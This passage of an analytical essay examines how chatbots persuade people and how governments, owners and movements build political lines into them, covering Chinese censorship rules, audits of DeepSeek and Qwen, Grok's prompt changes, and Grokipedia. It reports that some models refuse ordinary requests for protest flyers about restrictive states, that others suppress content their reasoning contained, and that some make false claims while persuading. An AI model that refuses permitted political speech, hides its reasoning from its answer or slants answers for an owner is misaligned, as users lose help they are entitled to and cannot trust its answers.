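Hackenburg and Tappin's team tried eight prompts, and the most persuasive was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

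This superficially resembles Habermas's ideal of people who follow the "unforced force of the better argument". Argyle refers to that ideal in her *Science* commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, but says it works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The factual prompt made the information less reliable, as 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with it, compared with 78% under other prompts. The errors didn't seem to aid persuasion, since an instruction to invent evidence made Llama no more persuasive. An honest operator therefore needn't lose much persuasive power by checking the claims, but one who trains only for persuasion will tend to get more false ones.

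Much of the effect fades. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift, and about a third remained in Lin's American experiment. Someone who uses a party's chatbot every week could renew the effect before it faded, but none of these experiments tested regular use.

### Does it help to know?

Just over half of the people who used a biased model in Fisher's experiment noticed the bias, but their choices shifted as much as those of people who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than average seemed slightly less affected, but only in some comparisons. Neither result establishes cause, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice a bias or to know about AI.

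In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some were randomly assigned to first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%, and they wrote more and argued more. Without it, 34.4% of people reversed their view, compared with 22.1% with it. ChatGPT had been instructed to tell the truth, so the warning also helped people keep mistaken beliefs.

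The type of disclosure matters too. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a notice protects users from persuasion. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot about issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no notice and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone without a label already knew that they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This roughly halved the shift, to 6.3 points.

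Telling users that a chatbot is meant to persuade them therefore helps much more than telling them it is an AI, but it doesn't remove the influence. The Americans in Lin's experiment knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still swayed them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to such notices and that an operator can write a misleading one.

### Who bears the cost

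The operator can avoid most of the damage to reasoning by training on accurate text, or by using a prompt instead of training. An operator who is open about the chatbot's purpose still faces disapproval. People who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A campaign that hides its purpose shifts opinion about twice as much as one that discloses it, and avoids this disapproval unless someone exposes it.

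A one-ideology model can disadvantage people who oppose its ideology even if they never use it, because someone else may use it to write about them. For example, a charity that asked a left-wing model for short profiles of its volunteers could get warmer ones for liberals than for conservatives, and the conservatives wouldn't know why.

Supporters of the doctrine are the most likely users of a chatbot that carries a party's name. They already agree with it, so it has less room to change their views, but they may hear more false claims that suit them and fewer corrections. Opponents changed their views the most in the experiments, but there researchers chose who talked to which chatbot, and few opponents would open a rival party's chatbot on their own. They are much more likely to encounter its doctrine, without warning, in an assistant that looks neutral.

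## How do states, owners and movements hard-code a political line?

Governments, company owners and political movements have all deliberately built a political line into chatbots. Their methods can be compared by who sets the line, how they build it in, whether users learn about it, and whether people who dislike it can use something else. Disclosure matters because people who have read a chatbot's instructions are harder to persuade, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. Alternatives matter because people can compare slanted chatbots only if they have access to more than one.

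### China's rules

China's government sets the line by law and leaves companies to apply it. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a list of virtues that the Communist Party promotes, such as patriotism and harmony. Article 4 also bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. An accurate report of a protest could count as harming the nation's image.

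Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Pan and Xu report that 238 services did so in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS.

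The assessment tests compliance with Article 4 and sets a pass mark. CEIAS describes the technical standards of February 2024, whose successor has been in force since November 2025. A company submits 2,000 test questions covering several kinds of risk, including discrimination and violations of core socialist values. The model must refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and it may wrongly refuse at most 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. The keyword lists aren't public, but CEIAS thinks they probably include the names of top leaders and terms such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan.

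A model that refused everything would fail this test. A company can pass by having its model refuse sensitive questions or by training it to give approved answers. Users are less likely to notice approved answers than refusals.

China's regulator continues to enforce its rules after models are released. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. According to its own report, which Pan and Xu quote, the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and tightened its rules for collecting web text, while other companies improved their detection and blocking of sensitive content. The Measures also require companies to screen and retrain their models. The government's line can therefore enter through the pretraining text, fine-tuning and the output filter. The American order on "woke" AI also uses state power to influence answers, but it covers models that federal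 agencies buy, while China's rules cover services for the public.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

To measure the result, Pan and Xu compiled 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They tested four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and some from 2025, and asked nearly all of them each question in 100 separate conversations.

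When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

DeepSeek's rate of completely wrong answers was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in this part of the test, although BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range at about 8%. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Another response disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, saying that no official information in China called him one. A third model described China's internet controls without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.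 Pan and Xu accept that a model may also invent an answer because it knows too little about a subject.

Chinese models might refuse more often than American ones for reasons unrelated to regulation. Their training text differs, as the evidence on state media showed, and their makers may have less money or different customers. If training text were the whole explanation, asking in English should remove most of the gap. Refusals fell in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models.

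Pan and Xu also separated out 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people can discuss publicly in China and find on the censored search engine Baidu. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. A general lack of skill or money would have affected these answers too.

ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested that dates from before the Measures took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu call this suggestive, but note that the model's academic origins could also explain it. They warn that they compared models at particular moments and cannot prove that regulation caused the censorship. Regulation is still the most plausible main cause, given the public legal duty, the audits and the concentration of refusals on sensitive subjects, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains.

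The study probably understates the censorship people in China experience, because Pan and Xu used developer interfaces. In their manual tests of consumer services, Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the conversation. DeepSeek refused even an ordinary request for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

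### From refusing to reframing

Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. Newer Chinese models seem to refuse less often and present the government's version of events more often. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine downloadable models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. Most of the 21,708 responses it collected were descriptions of politically sensitive images.

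A response counted as state-aligned if it advanced the Chinese government's official account of the subject. For example, a model might describe the 1989 photograph of a man blocking a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, or call a detention centre in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. The table shows the results for four generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned responses |
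|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A researcher who counted only refusals would conclude that Qwen had become more open. In a separate check, a search for typical refusal phrases identified only 4.6% of the state-aligned responses.

Four models are too few to establish a trend statistically. They also differ in size, and Qwen3.5 has a different architecture, so Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the change comes from political training. Human raters disagreed fairly often about which responses were state-aligned. But in a sample, the language model that judged the responses missed more than half of those that most raters identified as state-aligned, so the true rates may be higher.

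Chinese regulation accounts for only part of the framing. The two Western models gave state-aligned responses 1.6% of the time in English and 6.4% in Chinese, while the Chinese models' rate rose from 7.1% to 18.7%. Chinese text in the training data, including state media, could explain why language affects every model's responses.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found a similar pattern in text-only questions. An AI judge scored responses to 16 sensitive questions in Chinese from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). Qwen2.5 refused 6% of the questions, Qwen3 refused 25%, and two versions of Qwen3.5 refused none. Excluding refusals, the average score rose from 4.33 for Qwen2.5 to 4.83 for Qwen3 and 5.00 for Qwen3.5. On matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University, the models scored about 1.

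Sixteen questions are a small sample, and the larger Qwen3.5 model gave two answers so short that the judge also treated them as refusals. In Frank's results, human reviewers rated 88% of GLM-4's answers in Chinese as accurate and found no propaganda in them, while they found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5's. Chinese models therefore differ widely despite China's rules, at least among those that companies release for download.

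The official line can also appear in answers about other countries. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. Asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then described China's policies under the Communist Party. On sensitive topics, Kimi did something similar in about a third of its responses and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whether or not the country was friendly to China.

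On the ten most sensitive topics, China's official positions replaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones. Qwen's rate was about 14% in both languages. CEIAS ran each question once in each language and used Claude to judge the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, which may add their own instructions. The results therefore show what an OpenRouter customer might see, but the models may behave differently elsewhere.

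### Is the line in the model or in the service?

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether the answer omits something the reasoning included. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. The service blocked the question or returned a blank for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning included keywords from the topic but the answer included none. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming.

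Qiu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and asked it for an answer. R1's original answers often left out words that appeared in the second model's answers, including the Chinese words for "objective", "data" and "transparency". The missing keywords show that R1 could produce relevant reasoning that never reached its answer, although keywords are a crude measure because an answer can discuss a topic without naming it.

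The 1.9% rate is not directly comparable with the 36% of questions that DeepSeek refused in Pan and Xu's test, because Pan and Xu counted polite refusals as well as blocked questions and asked about different subjects. A model's "censorship rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and what counted as censorship.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one on DeepSeek's own service and the other on Amazon Web Services (AWS). They asked both copies and six other models 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, then measured how far each model's responses differed from the rest. The copy on DeepSeek's service stood out in every category, but the AWS copy did not. On 100 sensitive questions about the United States, the two copies were almost indistinguishable.

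This suggests that much of the censorship comes from something DeepSeek adds to its service, such as a filter. However, CEIAS describes another study, *R1dacted*, which found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 that researchers ran themselves. Both findings can be true if the model learned some censorship and the company's service adds more. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's method may also miss a mild slant, because it measures distance from a group of mostly Western models.

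The difference matters for people outside China, who can run a downloadable model on another host. Doing so may remove a company's filter, but not what the model has learned. The censorship can also pass into other companies' models. When Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small Llama model on responses from DeepSeek's own service, its answers on Chinese subjects diverged from those of the other models after one pass through the data. The effect grew with the share of DeepSeek's responses in the data.

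### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk presents Grok as a correction to left-wing bias in other companies' models, and xAI says its goal is to understand the universe. The survey by Hall and his colleagues gives some support to the complaint about bias. Trying only to remove that bias would be an attempt at neutrality, but several changes to Grok went further.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for adding it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts.

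Musk announced one change to Grok in July 2025. According to Brookings, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. A new version released the next day named low birth rates instead. The New York Times gave political questions to the May and July versions, and the July answers were further to the right on more than half of them.

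On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network, X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and later apologised, explaining that an update to the code around the chatbot, separate from the language model, had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so Grok copied extremist users.

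If this explanation is right, nobody at xAI ordered the antisemitism, but it resulted from instructions about tone that somebody at the company wrote. As in Graham and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a narrow change also affected what the model wrote about other subjects.

An owner's views can also reach a model without any instruction. Later that month, users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for its maker's. The company then told it to rely on its own analysis.

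The changes didn't make Grok consistently conservative. Brookings found that it moved right on the Political Compass, but a Pew Research Center quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Hall's raters also saw its answers as left-leaning in late summer 2025.

A study of the 2026 American midterm elections found a much clearer partisan pattern. The research studio Convovo asked two models to name, without hedging, one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

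Grok's choices seem to depend on what it finds online. It came across a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of cases and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some of the requests to Grok. These instructions didn't necessarily cause the result, but they show that publishing the main system prompt doesn't reveal everything a model receives.

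Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the study used developer interfaces and that the consumer apps declined to answer. OpenAI therefore objected that the result doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, replied that simple prompts could get similar recommendations from the apps.

By this measure, GPT leaned at least as strongly as Grok, so the size of a slant can't show who hard-coded one. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as Musk's promise to change an answer he disliked. Vice President JD Vance says the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) accuses him of overlooking Musk, the one owner "who's been caught doing it".

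Owners can also hard-code a line about their own company. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked 50 questions about sensitive subjects related to Meta, such as censorship by the company. Meta's chatbot differed clearly from the other models in nearly every category, but the downloadable version of Llama 4, the model behind the chatbot, did not. Meta, like DeepSeek, appears to have added something to its service.

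### Grokipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. The company presented it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokepedia". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested this claim on the biographies of 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The table shows the share of articles that each model rated neutral.

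| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15% | 35% |
| Grok | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | 84% | 90% |

The four judges differed widely in strictness, but all rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's. One of the judges was Grok, which wrote the Grokipedia articles, so simple bias against Grokipedia is an unlikely explanation.

Vlahos and colleagues also compared the ratings with experts' assessments of the politicians' parties. Grokipedia portrayed politicians from economically right-wing parties more favourably and those from parties that support LGBT equality less favourably. Wikipedia leaned slightly towards socially liberal politicians. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also favoured politicians from parties committed to free elections, so the results don't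 suggest a general preference for authoritarian politics.

The judge models used a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. When the researchers removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs, about 94% of the ratings kept the same direction. They haven't yet checked the models' ratings against human ones.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia and found that the shift to the right was not uniform. The Grokipedia biography seemed to come from a more conservative author than the Wikipedia one for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Among members of Congress with voting records, Grokipedia moved the biographies of the most conservative further right and those of the most liberal further left. Republicans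 whose races had received money from Musk's political action committee had no extra advantage.

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on a wide range of subjects. Some Grokipedia articles closely followed Wikipedia, but others differed sharply. Those that differed sharply cited more right-leaning news sources, mainly on history, religion, literature and art. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), Grokipedia as a whole still relies on left-leaning news sources, much as Wikipedia does. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026) also found that both encyclopedias mostly frame controversial topics in left-leaning ways, but it covered only six pairs of articles.

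The choice of sources is a concern even where the political lean is small. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, describes an analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, who found that Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. Wikipedia never cited InfoWars. These are a tiny share of Grokipedia's tens of millions of citations, but about 6% of the total came from sources that Wikipedia's editors had marked as unreliable or no longer acceptable.

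These studies show that Grokipedia often favours the right compared with Wikipedia, but not how the difference arose. xAI might have instructed Grok to write this way, or the lean might come from Grok's training or choice of sources. Mohammadi argues that Wikipedia's biases are easier to find because its human editors debate them in public. Vlahos and colleagues note that other companies' chatbots have cited Grokipedia, so its articles can reach people who never visit the site.

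### Chatbots that declare a side

Movements usually announce their politics, because the politics attract users. Brookings found that one example, Gab's Arya, gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. Arya changed its answers to 42.5% of the 80 questions when researchers repeated them, and it sometimes garbled its choices, as in "agreeStrongly".

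The Washington Post tested Arya months later and found that it mostly argued for the left. Gab may have changed the model in between, or Arya may have learned to choose conservative options in a quiz without learning to argue for them in its own words. In either case, a model's public label shows what its developer wants but doesn't guarantee that the model will behave that way.

Trump's media company owns the social network Truth Social, whose chatbot, Truth Search, uses the search service Perplexity. According to Brookings, the chatbot cites only a handful of conservative outlets, and some of the articles had little to do with the question. Its quiz answers still placed it in Pew's "outsider left" group, so the choice of sources didn't change the underlying model's politics, at least for questions like these.

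In 2023, David Rozado spent less than $300 fine-tuning a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to give right-wing answers, and named it RightWingGPT. He later made LeftWingGPT in a similar way, using material from left-leaning magazines and authors. Both were experiments, and their political direction depended on the texts he chose. He also helped build DepolarizingGPT, which answers each question with a left-wing, a right-wing and an integrating response.

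Left-of-centre politicians and parties have chatbots too, including the Labour politician Mark Sewards and Bermuda's Progressive Labour Party. These tend to represent one person or party, while Arya is presented as a general assistant. One possible reason is that Americans on the left have less need for their own general assistant, because the mainstream ones already seem closer to their views. Religious groups have also built chatbots around a doctrine. Magisterium AI, for example, answers questions about Catholic teaching from a library of Church documents and cites them.

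### The cases against the four questions

Disclosure is usually partial. A government can publish its law but hide its keyword list, and an owner can publish a system prompt but leave out other instructions. Users' alternatives depend on where they live. An American who dislikes Grok can easily switch to another assistant, but China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so a person there who dislikes one registered chatbot will mostly find others that follow the same rules.

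| Case | Who sets the line? | By what means? | Do users learn about it? | Can users go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots in China | The government, through companies | Choice of training text, fine-tuning, filters | The law is public; keyword lists aren't, and reframed answers look like ordinary ones | Hardly, inside China; easily, abroad |
| Grok | Musk and xAI | System prompt, further training, possibly the choice of web sources | Partly: xAI has published prompts, but researchers found extra instructions | Yes |
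| Grokipedia | xAI, though how far it intended the lean is unclear | Articles that Grok writes | The aim is public; the reasons behind an article's slant aren't | Yes, though other chatbots may cite it |
| Meta's chatbot, on Meta | Apparently Meta | Probably something added to the service | Unclear | Yes, including downloadable Llama 4 |
| Arya | Gab | Fine-tuning | Yes, though its answers don't always match the label | Yes |
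| Truth Search | Truth Social | Choice of sources | Users can see the sources | Yes |
| RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT | Rozado | Fine-tuning | Yes, in the name | Yes; both were experiments |
| Party chatbots | The party or politician | Manifestos, policies and instructions | Yes, in the name | Yes, where rival parties can operate freely |

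## Is a model tuned to one ideology authoritarian by nature?

Users can leave a party's chatbot much more easily than people in China can escape the official line. Anyone who calls every model tuned to one ideology authoritarian by nature has to treat this difference as secondary and find the fault in the model itself. The claim could mean that such a model works only under concentrated control, that it expresses authoritarian values whatever its ideology, or that it always gives its owner power over what other people can know or say.

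### Machines that take a side

Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* is the best-known source of the idea that a machine can require a particular form of government. He defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and argues that a technology can be political in two ways.

Some technologies settle a dispute through their design. In the mid-1880s the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders. He spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost. The company abandoned them after three years, but by then McCormick had broken the union.

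Such an effect can occur without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and roughly 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Winner knew of no one who thought these changes were the result of a plot.

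Winner's most famous example is less reliable. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, put about 200 low overpasses across the parkways of Long Island. Some left only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Winner followed Moses's biographer, Robert Caro, in writing that Moses chose the height to keep poor and Black people, who usually travelled by bus, away from the beach. *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (Neff, 2025) reports that historians largely discount this claim. The overpasses were low and Moses may have been a racist, but that doesn't establish why he built them that way. This weakens the example more than Winner's argument, which also covers designs that nobody intended to be unfair, such as buildings that shut out disabled people through neglect.

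A language model can also settle a dispute by design. Suppose a city replaces its housing advice line with a model fine-tuned on landlords' opinions. Tenants with a broken boiler would hear about their duty to pay rent but not about their right to complain, and the city would have taken a side without a vote. Still, the city could switch to another model the next day. Winner says that technologies of this sort are flexible, and that people could have built or placed a similar device with very different political results. The housing model is therefore political, but this does not make it authoritarian by nature.

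Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies are inherently political, because adopting them brings a form of rule with it. Some require that form of rule, as with the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any government, democratic or not, has to keep it under a rigid chain of command. Others only favour one. Advocates of solar power argued that it suits a democratic society because small communities can run it themselves, but they didn't claim that it needs democracy. Winner also separates the conditions inside a technology's operation from those in the society around it. A democracy can run its nuclear weapons by strict command, but it has to stop that style of authority from spreading into the rest of society.

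A one-ideology model does not require central rule, as RightWingGPT and Satoshi 7B show. The weaker claim is more plausible, because people who download a model can fine-tune it again, so an owner who wants every user to get the same doctrine has to keep the model on its own servers. Central control therefore helps an owner enforce a doctrine, but a model can have one without it. Winner makes a similar point about ships, which may need one captain and an obedient crew at sea but only a caretaker at the dock.

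### Tanks, rifles and small models

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks "inherently tyrannical" and rifles "inherently democratic".

Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applies the contrast to language models in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, language models looked to him like tanks, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build them. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that they would be more like muskets, because more organisations were building models and some useful ones could run on a personal computer.

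Neff is less hopeful. She argues that AI concentrates power because it depends on data centres, and reports that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. Both views can be right, because pretraining a leading model is expensive but fine-tuning a small one is cheap. A movement with little money can have its own chatbot, but it usually has to start from a model that a richer organisation made.

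Orwell distinguishes weapons by who can make them, whatever cause their owners fight for. By that measure, a giant company's neutral assistant is closer to a tank than a small movement's partisan chatbot is. Stanley's worst case doesn't depend on a particular doctrine either. He fears that one or a few organisations will control the models everyone uses and shape what people learn by choosing which biases to correct, ignore or add.

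Laws can counter a technology's tendency to favor either central control or freedom. Stanley's examples are broadcast television, which suits central control but can stay free under rules on independence and competition, and the photocopier, which Soviet dissidents used to spread forbidden texts. Manufacturers can help the police by making copiers mark each page so that investigators can trace it.

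### Do models favour authoritarian values?

A model could need no central control and still praise obedience and strong leaders. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of leaning as separate from left and right. Left and right usually disagree about matters such as taxes and welfare within a democracy. The democratic-authoritarian axis concerns whether power rests on free elections and checks on government, or on concentrated authority and limited political competition. A party's chatbot could therefore be far to the left or right and still defend elections.

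Researchers tested eight general-purpose models in English and Mandarin, beginning with the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that Theodor Adorno and others designed to detect authoritarian attitudes. The models rated 30 statements, such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6. In English, all of them averaged below the midpoint of 3.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, at 1.89. Every model scored higher in Mandarin, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86 in Mandarin, above the midpoint but almost the same as the average for people in the 1950s, about 3.84.

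The researchers then asked the models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approves of how the leader handles the economy. They converted each answer *x*, from 1 to 4, with the formula (*x* − 2.5)/1.5, so that −1 means complete disapproval and +1 complete approval. The table shows the average scores for leaders of authoritarian and democratic countries. It leaves out Claude and Grok, which often refused to answer.

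| Model | English: authoritarian leaders | English: democratic leaders | Mandarin: authoritarian leaders | Mandarin: democratic leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

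All six models preferred democratic leaders in both languages, although the gap was smaller in Mandarin for every model except Gemini. In English, the two Chinese models showed a slightly larger gap than GPT-4o. The language of the question seems to matter more here than the developer's country, which fits Waight and colleagues' findings about state media. The differences are small on a scale from −1 to +1, and the researchers asked about each leader only once per model and language.

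In the last test, which had no obvious connection with politics, the models had to name role models for 222 nationalities. On average, 38% of the names in English were political figures, and another model classed 36% of those as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45% and 42%. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the models often took "role model" to mean an important person. When the researchers defined it as someone with a good influence on others, authoritarian names became less common but didn't disappear.

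These were ordinary assistants, so a model doesn't need a single doctrine to treat dictators kindly. The study doesn't show how a doctrine would change the scores. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* comes closer to testing this, because it added an explicit political label to each of its invented personas. Labelling the personas right-wing and authoritarian moved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 7.18 points towards the authoritarian end of the Political Compass, and an 8-billion-parameter version 3.71 points. Labelling them left-wing and libertarian moved the larger model only 1.90 points the other way.

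Part of the difference arises because the models already gave left-wing and libertarian answers and had little room to go further. The experiment paired right with authoritarian and left with libertarian, and didn't test right-libertarian or left-authoritarian positions. It shows that a large model readily takes an authoritarian position when instructed to, but not that a conservative doctrine leads to one. Satoshi 7B's doctrine is libertarian and right-wing on economics, which is one of the untested pairs.

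### Democratic opinions and refused flyers

A model can also favour democracy in its opinions and still give less help to people who oppose authoritarian rulers. Osmonbekov's Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (August 2026) reported that leading American models refused more than twice as often to criticise governments that restrict speech as to criticise freer ones. The finding comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it but had no role in the study, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026).

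In March 2026 the Board's researchers sent requests from an address in Australia to ten models, eight from American companies and two from DeepSeek. They asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about authorities in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others.

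Refusal rates differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive places and 16% of the rest. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. The rates were 30% and 0% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 35% and 7% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests in both groups, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In several refusals, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia.

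The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions. The models refused to answer equally often for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. But they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, usually because of the legal and physical danger rather than support for the rulers.

As a result, a person in Sydney planning a protest outside the Chinese consulate may get less help than one planning a protest outside the American consulate. This looks like authoritarian control, but it would meet Glasius's definition only if a political actor were behind it. The Board couldn't find the cause, which might be the training data, general caution or deliberate restrictions. Local laws can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate.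 Osmonbekov adds that the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

The Board calls the effect "censorship-by-proxy". None of these ten models is known to be tuned to one ideology, so a single doctrine is probably not what serves the rulers here.

### The case that one doctrine is enough

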